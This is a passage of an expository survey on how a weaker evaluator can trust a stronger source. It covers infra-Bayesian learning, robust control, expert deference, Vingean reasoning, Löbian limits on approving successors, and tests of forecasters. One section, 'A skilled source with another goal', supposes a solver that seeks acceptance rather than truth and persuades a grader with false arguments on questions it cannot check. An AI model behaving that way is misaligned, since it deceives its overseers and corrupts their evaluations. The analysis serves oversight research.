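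The drawback is that the grader's updated state depends on its goals and on what it would have done after observations it never made. An infra-Bayesian generally can't pass its offsets to someone with different goals, the way a Bayesian can pass on its posterior.

### What the regret guarantees promise

A learner's regret is how much more it could have earned with better knowledge. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that choose an action in each of T rounds, observe the outcome and receive a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns to each action *a* a credal set M(*a*) of distributions over outcomes. M is true if the actual distribution lies within M(*a*) in every round, whatever has happened so far. The distribution may change from round to round, and an opponent who has watched the learner may choose it.

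The regret with respect to a true hypothesis M is

T × max_a min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[reward] − expected total reward.

The first term is the value the learner could have guaranteed itself if it had known M from the start. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the learner has low regret on all of them, its average reward will be close to or above the highest value that any of them guarantees.

Suppose the solver's chance of being right on hard questions varies between 0.82 and 0.97, in a pattern too complex for the grader to describe. No precise hypothesis in the grader's class is true, but the hypothesis "at least 0.8 on each question" is true. Under that hypothesis, acting earns an average of at least 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2 per question, so a grader with low regret will average at least nearly 0.2 in the long run. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022)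 that the true environment only needs to lie somewhere inside the set. However, the grader must find out whether the answers it acts on were right.

Bayes' rule can't be used directly to learn which sets are true, because a set doesn't give the data a single probability. Appel and Kosoy's method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, who bets against the market's forecast whenever it lies outside that hypothesis's set. The method chooses the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably profits from forecasts far outside that hypothesis's set, but the bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, so there can't be many such forecasts. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards.

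With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, between the forecast and the nearest member of the set. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, the total is at most about 12.2, however many rounds there are. This is close to the corresponding bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

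For two classes of problem, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of the average over 100. One class is multi-step tasks with a limited number of states, for which the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve √T for these tasks. A bounded evaluator can therefore drop the assumption of realizability, but it may lack the computing power to run the algorithm.

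The benchmark is also modest, since a learner has zero regret if it earns what the worst case allows, even if a bolder choice would have earned much more. Appel and Kosoy defend this benchmark by pointing to multi-step problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles simple repeated choices with finitely many outcomes. The agent's belief is a set, stored as a finite list of the members at its corners. This is enough because the update never creates new corners. With a single member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four standard problems with two actions.

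In the next test, the first action succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second action, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it earns 0.3 less per round than the first action would have. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first action can fall short by 0.5. This is weak evidence for the new method, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second action, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

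Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which the source predicts the agent. The agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and a visible $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested, but it had nothing to learn because it knew α and all the payoffs in advance.

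The most informative test has two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else affects the reward. In a risky world, the action that looks better occasionally loses 1,000 in reward. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to risky worlds, and either choose the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or use Thompson sampling. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the true world.

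| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
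| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the right one. For it to have this advantage, the wrong prior had to be extreme. The reported regrets imply that choosing the trap in a risky world adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the better action in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which action looked better would therefore avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above 4%.

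In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Each mistake adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 corresponds to choosing the worse action 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This growth doesn't contradict Appel and Kosoy's theorems, which measure regret against the worst-case value.

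### Caution and the choice of set

The trap experiment supports the common objection that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. The maximin rule also ignores everything about an act except its worst case. For example, a grader who puts p between 0.74 and 0.99 refrains, while one who puts it between 0.76 and 0.78 acts. Any plan could end with the planner having a fatal stroke in the next minute, but sensible people don't choose plans on that basis.

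Infra-Bayesians reply that they assume the worst only within each hypothesis and can still average over hypotheses with a prior. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.9 to "at least 0.85 on each hard question" and 0.1 to a hypothesis that allows anything. Acting has a worst-case value of 0.4 under the first hypothesis and −3 under the second, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.06, and the grader acts. A pure maximin grader would consider only the −3. Similarly, an agent can learn from experience to give more weight to a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and then plan accordingly.

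This reply answers the charge of blanket pessimism, but it makes the decision depend on a prior again. For example, the grader would refrain if it gave the second hypothesis a probability of 0.15. The evaluator also has to decide which questions to average over and which to leave to the worst case. Aryal and colleagues' agent was so cautious because they left the difference between safe and risky worlds to the worst case.

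Appel and Kosoy's guarantees reduce the dependence on any one set of probabilities, because a learner can include wide and narrow sets together and do nearly as well as the best true set allows. But the learner can do this only with feedback, so on hard questions that nobody can check, the grader's choice of set still determines its decision.

### Must the partial hypotheses be true?

The regret guarantees require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. An evaluator can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but under that hypothesis the grader is guaranteed only the 0 it gets from refraining. The guarantee is useful only if the class also contains a true hypothesis that rules out enough bad outcomes.

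Even then, low regret allows some foolish behaviour. Suppose an agent loses 10 whenever it observes a 1, and loses a further 1 whenever it chooses action Y instead of X. Its choices have no effect on the observations, so it should always choose X. Consider a policy that chooses Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and chooses X after the first exception. If the class contains only the hypothesis that anything may happen, this policy has almost no regret. In the worst case the agent observes a 1 every round and loses 10 each time, compared with an average loss of only 6 per round under the alternating pattern. The guarantee therefore allows the agent to keep choosing Y in an environment that really does alternate.

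Adding the hypothesis "every other observation is 0" removes this freedom. A sensible agent then loses at most 5 per round on average, so the foolish policy has a regret of 1 per round. An added hypothesis can help even if it captures only part of the pattern. Suppose the observation is 1 at every position not divisible by a square number greater than 1, and 0 elsewhere. About 60.8% of the observations are then 1s, while the hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0" allows up to 66.7%. The difference lets the opponent gain about 0.59 per round, which is less than the 1 it could gain by tricking the agent into choosing Y, so a policy with low regret can't be tricked in this way.

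In general, the agent's hypotheses must explain most of the good things that happen to it. Otherwise it may have good luck that none of them explains, and the guarantee then doesn't stop it from doing something it has already learned is harmful. An algorithm that always follows the best plan of some plausible hypothesis would probably avoid such actions, but low regret alone doesn't ensure this. We don't know how detailed the hypotheses would have to be for a real environment. Partial hypotheses are much easier to get right than complete ones, but an evaluator may still need more of them than it can handle.

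### Penalising distance from a reference model

A credal set has a sharp edge, so a distribution just outside it has no influence on the decision. Economists who study the fear of misspecification often use a gradual penalty. In the robust control models of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the agent has a reference model P that it regards as a useful approximation. It values an act at

min_Q { E_Q[u] + θ × D(Q‖P) },

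where u is the act's payoff, Q ranges over all alternative models, and D is the KL divergence. An alternative that makes the act look bad counts for less the further it is from P. The number θ expresses the agent's trust in P. The minimum has a simple formula, −θ ln E_P[exp(−u/θ)].

If the grader's reference model is p = 0.9, the value of acting on a hard answer depends on θ as follows:

| θ | Value of acting | Value of p in the worst case |
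|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.14 |

The grader therefore acts if θ is 2 or more and refrains if it is 1.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues replace the single reference model with a set of models and measure each alternative's distance from the nearest one. This separates the agent's uncertainty about which of its models is best from its worry that none of them is right. If θ is unlimited, only the uncertainty remains and the rule becomes maximin over the set. If the grader's set contains both 0.6 and 0.9, acting is worth −0.6 when θ is unlimited and −0.99 when θ = 5.

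In Giacomo Lanzani's model, the agent's fear of misspecification fades when its models explain the past well and grows when they don't. Depending on how quickly the agent reacts to unexplained evidence, its long-run behaviour can resemble ordinary expected-value maximisation, robust control or maximin, and it may also cycle between bold and cautious choices. Linking caution to poor fit seems sensible when the data can reveal the problem. But the grader's first twenty easy answers look unremarkable under 0.9, so they would give it little reason to worry about the hard ones.

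Choosing θ raises the same difficulty as choosing the edges of a credal set. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting it so that the worst-case model would be hard to distinguish from the reference model with the available data. This rule doesn't limit the grader's caution on hard questions, because a solver that always gets them wrong could have given the same answers to the easy ones.

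## Trusting a source whose outputs cannot be predicted

An evaluator without a good model of a source doesn't always have to prepare for the worst. A club chess player facing a master can't predict the master's moves, but can be confident that the master will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built an account of reasoning about smarter agents on cases like this. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves.

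They still knew that it would try to win. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In this state, the evaluator becomes less confident about a source's exact actions but more confident about their final outcome as the source becomes more capable.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that on every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. According to Arbital, this is possible only because you lack the computing power to work out what your move-by-move probabilities imply for the whole game.

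You should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which player makes it. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that giving up the queen wins in some position. If Deep Blue gives up its queen exactly when that wins, you should expect the sacrifice with probability 1%, and if you see it, you should be certain that it wins. RandomBlue also gives up its queen with probability 1%, but does so whether or not the sacrifice wins. After seeing RandomBlue's sacrifice, you should still give it a 1% chance of winning.

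The conclusion about Deep Blue depends on how rarely it blunders. If it also plays the sacrifice in 0.1% of the cases where it loses, the probability that the sacrifice wins is about 91%, but this falls to about 50% if it does so in 1% of them. A surprising output from a skilled source is therefore strong evidence only if the source's rate of serious error is well below the evaluator's prior probability that the output is good. A club player facing an unfamiliar source can't reason this way because the player doesn't yet know how skilled the source is.

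### Relative efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines how much better than the evaluator a source must be for this reasoning to hold. An agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. The definition has two parts:

- **Epistemic efficiency:** you can't predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong.
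- **Instrumental efficiency:** the agent's strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

An epistemically efficient agent can still make mistakes. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could use your reasoning to correct the estimate. Share prices are also often wrong, but few people can reliably say in which direction. If an instrumentally efficient agent doesn't choose a move that looks better to you, either your move has a flaw or its move is better than you think.

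Efficiency is stricter than superiority, because a program could beat every grandmaster and still occasionally make a move that a grandmaster can recognise as a mistake. The Arbital entry describes a modern chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary player, but not companies as efficient relative to the public, since a share price often jumps when a company drops a policy that investors had long known was a mistake. A commenter objects that few arguments about advanced AI depend on such a strong property, because people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans only in some ways. An evaluator has to establish the efficiency of such a system separately for each domain.

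### A skilled source with another goal

The club player can conclude that the master will win only if they know that the master wants to win, is good at chess, and is playing in circumstances that don't change either fact. Any of these premises can fail for another source. The first fails if the source is skilled but pursues a different goal. For example, a solver's goal might be to have the grader accept its answers, whether or not they are right.

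A solver whose goal is to have its answer accepted will give the most persuasive argument it can find. If that argument is unexpected, it looks like insight to a grader that assumes the solver wants to be right. The solver's skill still makes one outcome predictable, which is that the grader will accept the answer. Instrumental efficiency doesn't protect the grader, because it depends on the solver's own preferences. Epistemic efficiency doesn't either, because even if the solver's private estimates are unbiased, it chooses what to tell the grader to serve its own goal.

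Arbital suggests that if the consequences of an agent's past actions have a compact description, the evaluator can try treating that description as the agent's goal. This doesn't help if the evaluator could check all the past answers, because being right was the best way to get them accepted. "Give correct answers" and "give answers that the evaluator accepts" then fit the record equally well. Skill is often easier to recognise than purpose. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could tell that its makers were good engineers without knowing what the machine was for.

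The premise about competence holds only for the kinds of questions on which the solver has been tested, which here are easy ones. On hard questions, this solver needs to be good at persuasion. The better it is, the more likely the grader is to accept a false argument, since the grader could see through a clumsy one.

Circumstances also change when the grader moves from questions it can check to ones it can't, because a plausible error then serves the solver as well as the truth does. Similarly, a master who has won every game so far may lose the next one on purpose after betting on the opponent.

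In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero discusses "strategic expertise", where experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the listener's. Guerrero points out that a listener can lack good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity without having good grounds to distrust it. The grader is in that position after twenty easy answers.

### Adopting an expert's probabilities

Philosophers usually express deference to an expert as a rule about conditional probability:

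P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x.

Under expert deference, if a forecaster gives rain a probability of 40%, you should too. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, notes that some authors define an expert as anyone whose probabilities you would adopt on learning them, which doesn't help you find one. The rule treats the expert as calibrated, meaning that 40% of the events they call 40% likely happen. Roussos defends this as a reasonable simplification. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but we usually don't know which way they err, and we still expect to do better by adopting their probabilities than by keeping our own prior.

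The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who reason better. If an expert knows everything you know and more, you can adopt their probability unchanged. If they reason better but lack some of your evidence, you should adopt the probability they would give after learning that evidence. For example, if a doctor says a drug has a 70% chance of helping you but doesn't know that it didn't work for you last year, you should mention this and ask again.

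The rule applies to one claim at a time, but you could also learn all of the expert's probabilities at once and adopt them together. Gallow proves in *Local and Global Deference* that the two policies differ only for one kind of expert. In the simplest case, three possible states are arranged in a circle, and the expert gives a probability of one half to the actual state and one half to the next. If you consider the three states equally likely, you can follow the rule for every claim. But you can work out the actual state from the expert's full set of probabilities, so you should become certain of it while the expert stays at one half. Gallow thinks this exception doesn't matter, because adding an irrelevant coin toss to the description of the states removes it.

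### Total trust

The expert in Gallow's example doesn't know what its own opinions are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it isn't certain that its opinions are the expert ones. You can't adopt all of a modest expert's opinions. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that its opinions are the expert ones. Once you assume that they are, you have to give that claim a probability of 1.

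A popular repair, which Hall helped to develop, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and you give each a probability of 0.5. If A is true, the expert gives A only 0.2, and if B is true, it gives B only 0.2. Anyone who learned this expert's opinions, including the expert itself, would become certain of the truth. You therefore satisfy the repaired rule, even though you would lose every time if you let this expert choose your bets.

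Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather let the expert's probabilities make it than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

The expert in the last example fails this test, because when its probability for A is 0.8, yours should be 0. If it instead gave A a probability of 0.9 when A is true, and gave B a probability of 0.8 when B is true, it would still be modest but would pass. Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

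Most experts deserve trust only on some questions, so Dorst and colleagues also define total trust for a limited topic. On such a topic, you can totally trust an expert without copying it, even if the expert isn't modest. Suppose a reviewer rates the solver's answers. It gives a quarter of them probability 1 of being right, and all of those are right. It gives another quarter probability 0, and all of those are wrong. It gives the rest probability 0.6, but only half of those are right. The grader gains 9 by acting on a right answer and loses 11 by acting on a wrong one, so it expects to gain by acting if the answer's probability of being right is above 0.55.

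Without the reviewer, the grader knows only that half the answers are right, so it never acts and earns nothing. If it uses the reviewer's probabilities unchanged, it acts on every answer rated 1 or 0.6 and earns an average of 1.75 per question. If it corrects the 0.6 ratings to 0.5, it acts only on answers rated 1 and earns 2.25. Following the reviewer is better than ignoring it, but the grader does best by combining the reviewer's ratings with what it knows about them.

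### The wrong expert and the selected opinion

All these rules specify what to believe given the expert's opinion. But an evaluator often learns something else, such as that someone claiming to be the expert stated an opinion.

Suppose that a genuine reviewer gives a fifth of all answers a 0.9 probability of being right, and 90% of those are right. There is a 10% chance that the grader is instead dealing with an impostor, who rates every answer 0.9 and is right 30% of the time. A rating of 0.9 raises the probability of an impostor to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%, because the impostor gives that rating more often. The answer is therefore right with probability 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.3, or about 0.69. If acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 3, a grader who adopts the reviewer's 0.9 expects to gain 0.6 but loses about 0.26 on average.

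Deference can also fail when every expert is genuine. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one half, and five calibrated experts examine it independently. Each gives it a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. A salesperson who wants you to believe the claim shows you one expert who said 0.7, if there is one. You then learn only that at least one of the five said 0.7. The probability of that is 0.998 if the claim is true and 0.832 if it is false, so your probability should rise only to about 0.55. If the salesperson had twenty experts to choose from, it should barely rise at all.

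### How can a novice choose between two experts?

Copying also gives no answer when experts disagree. Roussos notes that you can't adopt two different probabilities for the same claim, and if you adopt them one after the other, you end up with the last expert's probability. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

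A novice usually can't judge whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of greater expertise. A judge who relies on this sign treats an argument partly as testimony, and a weak judge reading a stronger model's critique can do the same. Speed and fluency are much poorer signs, because people can acquire them through coaching.

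Agreement from other experts seems like stronger evidence, but Goldman shows that it may add nothing. Suppose one expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so that the expert's acceptance multiplies the odds of a claim by 4. When a second expert also accepts it, the odds change by a further factor of

P(second accepts | first accepts, claim true) / P(second accepts | first accepts, claim false).

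If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first believes, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. A disciple who follows the first expert 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, also adds nothing. An equally reliable, independent second expert multiplies the odds by another 4. Two independent experts therefore outweigh one equally reliable expert with ten disciples by odds of 4 to 1.

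John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that experts form their views independently. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field very often learn from the same people. A colleague who studies an expert's reasons, and would have rejected the claim if those reasons were bad, still adds some evidence without being fully independent. A novice may reasonably expect scientists to examine one another's work in this way, but often can't tell how independent they are, and then has little reason to side with a modest majority. Credentials raise the same problem, because the people who award them are partly certifying that the recipients agree with them.

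A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because agreement within the field hides it.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. A novice who can't work out an answer may still be able to check it later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one occurs. Likewise, a car owner who has no idea how to repair an engine can tell whether it starts. When there are thousands of possible answers, even a few successes are hard to explain by luck. Formal tests can make such comparisons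 of forecasts and outcomes precise. Experts with good records can then vouch for others, including people they have trained.

Goldman concedes that novices can often get none of this evidence. A juror, for instance, can't investigate an expert witness's past work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and also describes it as extremely unpromising for novices to settle the disputed issue themselves.

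### Approving a successor by its design

An evaluator that can see how a source works may be able to trust the source because of its design. Arbital uses the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about what an agent will bring about when one can't predict its exact outputs. Deep Blue's programmers did this when they concluded from how it searched through possible games that it would try to win. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every list in order without knowing which lists it will receive.

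An agent faces this problem when it builds a more capable successor or changes its own code. If it could work out everything the successor would do, it would hardly need the successor. The agent therefore has to establish a general statement, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe", without checking each action.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this that comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system, T, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. The agent would like to argue as follows:

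1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 from the successor's design. Step 2 only expresses trust in the agent's own way of reasoning, but T can't prove it in general. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", T also proves A. T can therefore prove step 2 only for actions that it can prove safe directly. If it proved step 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

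The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". If we add the assumption that A is false, the enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove A, and therefore that adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since assuming that A is false contradicts T, T proves A.

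The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system that T can prove trustworthy. But the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

A human evaluator can instead trust T for reasons that T can't prove, such as its long record of use in mathematics, and accept step 2 on that evidence. The evaluator still has to understand the design well enough to establish step 1, and still has to define "safe" correctly. With the wrong definition, the evaluator could rely on a flawless proof and approve a successor that competently pursues the wrong goal.

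## Testing a forecaster by its record

An evaluator that can't inspect a source's design can still compare the source's predictions with what happened. This record is hardest to judge when the predictions are probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains, that one outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong.

Economists and computer scientists study this problem by imagining a tester who knows nothing about the weather. Each day a forecaster states the probability of rain for the next day, and the tester then sees whether it rains. Eventually the tester must pass or fail the forecaster. An informed forecaster knows the law of nature, meaning the true probability of rain each day given everything that has happened so far. An uninformed forecaster doesn't know the law, but knows how the test works and wants to pass it.

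### Calibration

The most familiar test is calibration, which requires rain on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance, and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the departure from this ideal by

C = Σ_p (n_p / t) × (r_p − p)²,

where t is the number of days, n_p is the number of days with forecast p, and r_p is the proportion of those days on which it rained.

Suppose wet and dry days alternate. The table compares three forecasters by C and by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

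| Forecaster | Forecast for wet days | Forecast for dry days | C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Bruno | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clara | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ada and Bruno are both perfectly calibrated, although Bruno has missed the pattern entirely. Clara is slightly miscalibrated but much more useful than Bruno. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score, which rewards a forecaster for separating wet days from dry ones as well as for calibration.

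A worse problem with calibration is that a forecaster can achieve it in any weather without knowing anything. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The forecaster has to randomise, because a fixed rule could face weather built like Putnam's string, with rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and C would then be at least 0.25. Drawing each forecast at random can avoid this, even if the weather depends on the method and on all past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on the current draw.

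*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) shows how randomising helps on a simpler test. The forecaster gets a penalty when its forecast is on the wrong side of 50% and a credit when it is on the right side. It fails if, after a long time, penalties exceed credits by more than some small fraction of the number of days. An informed forecaster passes with high probability, because the side it picks is right at least half the time on average.

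The uninformed forecaster says only "25%" or "75%". It counts the net penalties for each separately, and chooses each forecast with probability proportional to the net penalties of the other. Suppose "75%" has 6 net penalties and "25%" has 2. The forecaster then says "25%" with probability 6/8 and "75%" with probability 2/8.

The sum of the squares of the two counts is now 36 + 4 = 40. If it rains, the sum becomes 45 with probability 3/4 and 29 with probability 1/4, which averages 41. If it stays dry, the sum becomes 37 with probability 3/4 and 53 with probability 1/4, which also averages 41. Whatever the weather, the expected sum rises by at most 1 a day. This lets the forecaster pass without having learned anything about rain. After 10,000 days, the expected sum is at most 10,000, so the expected total of net penalties is at most about 141, or 1.4% of the days.

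A stricter tester could check calibration on selected days. For example, if the weather keeps repeating two wet days and then two dry days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones. Even so, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can eventually pass, at the same time, all such checks that a computer program could carry out.

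### Sandroni's theorem

Alvaro Sandroni showed in the same year that the problem extends beyond calibration. He considered every test that produces a result after a finite number of days and passes an informed forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε under every possible law of nature. For any such test, some uninformed forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of weather.

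The proof, which Foster and Vohra outline, treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature:

1. Nature chooses a law and the forecaster chooses a method of forecasting. The forecaster wins if it passes the test and nature wins if it fails. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose that nature has to announce its strategy first. If nature randomises among several laws, the result is itself a law, because averaging the probabilities that they give to each sequence of weather gives another set of probabilities.
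3. The forecaster can now forecast according to the announced law. This makes it an informed forecaster, so it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to everything nature could announce. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of play doesn't matter in a game like this. So the forecaster also has a single randomised method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it has to choose first, knowing nothing about the law.

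An uninformed forecaster can pass the test because the tester insists that an informed forecaster must pass under every possible law. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that the uninformed forecaster only has to pass as often as an informed one would under the law that makes the test hardest to pass, and doesn't have to compete with someone who knows the actual weather.

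Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests the tester might use and how likely each one is, because a random choice among tests that satisfy Sandroni's conditions also satisfies them. Requiring a low average log loss doesn't help either, because the tester would have to know what loss to expect from an informed forecaster, which depends on the law. A forecaster who says "50%" every day has a loss of one bit a day, which is the best possible result if the weather behaves like flips of a fair coin, but a poor one if wet and dry days alternate.

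*Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that demanding bold predictions, in the spirit of Karl Popper, also fails to expose uninformed forecasters. In its simplest example, an expert must name a colour that nobody will draw from an urn, and is penalised if someone draws it. If there are twenty colours, an expert who knows nothing can name one at random and will be wrong only 5% of the time, whatever the urn contains. The paper extends this argument to theories about endless sequences of data. In a later model, from *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023), demanding falsifiable theories does separate experts from non-experts, provided that the experts can gather more information.

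### What computing power changes

Sandroni's proof shows that a successful method exists, but not how to find it or how long it takes to run. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) construct a fast test. To always pass it, an uninformed forecaster would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

Their simplest version uses factoring. The tester reads the record of wet and dry days as a string of 1s and 0s that encodes a number m, followed by a list of other numbers. The forecaster fails only if two things happen:

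- The list turns out to be the correct prime factorisation of m.
- After seeing m, the forecaster gave that list a probability below ε.

An informed forecaster fails with probability below ε under every probability law. If the true probability of the correct list is at least ε, the forecaster says so and passes. If it is below ε, the forecaster can fail only when the correct list appears, which happens with probability below ε.

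An uninformed forecaster has to be ready for a law under which the correct factors always follow m. For instance, the weather might encode 8,633 and then 97 and 89. To pass, the forecaster must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε as soon as it sees m. Anyone could then factor m by drawing lists of numbers at random from its forecasts and checking whether the numbers in each list multiply to m. With ε = 5%, this would take about twenty attempts on average. No publicly known program for ordinary computers can factor very large numbers quickly. Fortnow and Vohra also describe a stronger test, in which the forecaster must act as the prover in an interactive proof and so must solve even harder problems.

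*Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A program is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A test is complete if it passes an informed forecaster with high probability. Chung and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time program can generate the outcomes, then for every complete polynomial-time test, some polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about how the outcomes are generated can pass with high probability.

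The theorem doesn't show that an efficient forecaster can pass the factoring test, even though the test is complete and runs in polynomial time, because the two results make different assumptions about nature. In the factoring proof, the weather may reveal the factors of any number, so a program that simulated nature would have to factor numbers itself. Chung and colleagues assume that nature does only what an efficient program could do.

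A variant of the factoring test is harder to reconcile with their theorem. In it, nature is a program that picks two large primes at random and writes down their product, followed by the primes. The program can do this efficiently because it chooses the factors before it writes the product. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to work out the true probability of the next digit. If the theorem applied when nature has hidden information of this kind, the forecaster could factor large numbers. The results are consistent if nature's program must calculate each day's probability from the public record, since it then has no hidden information.

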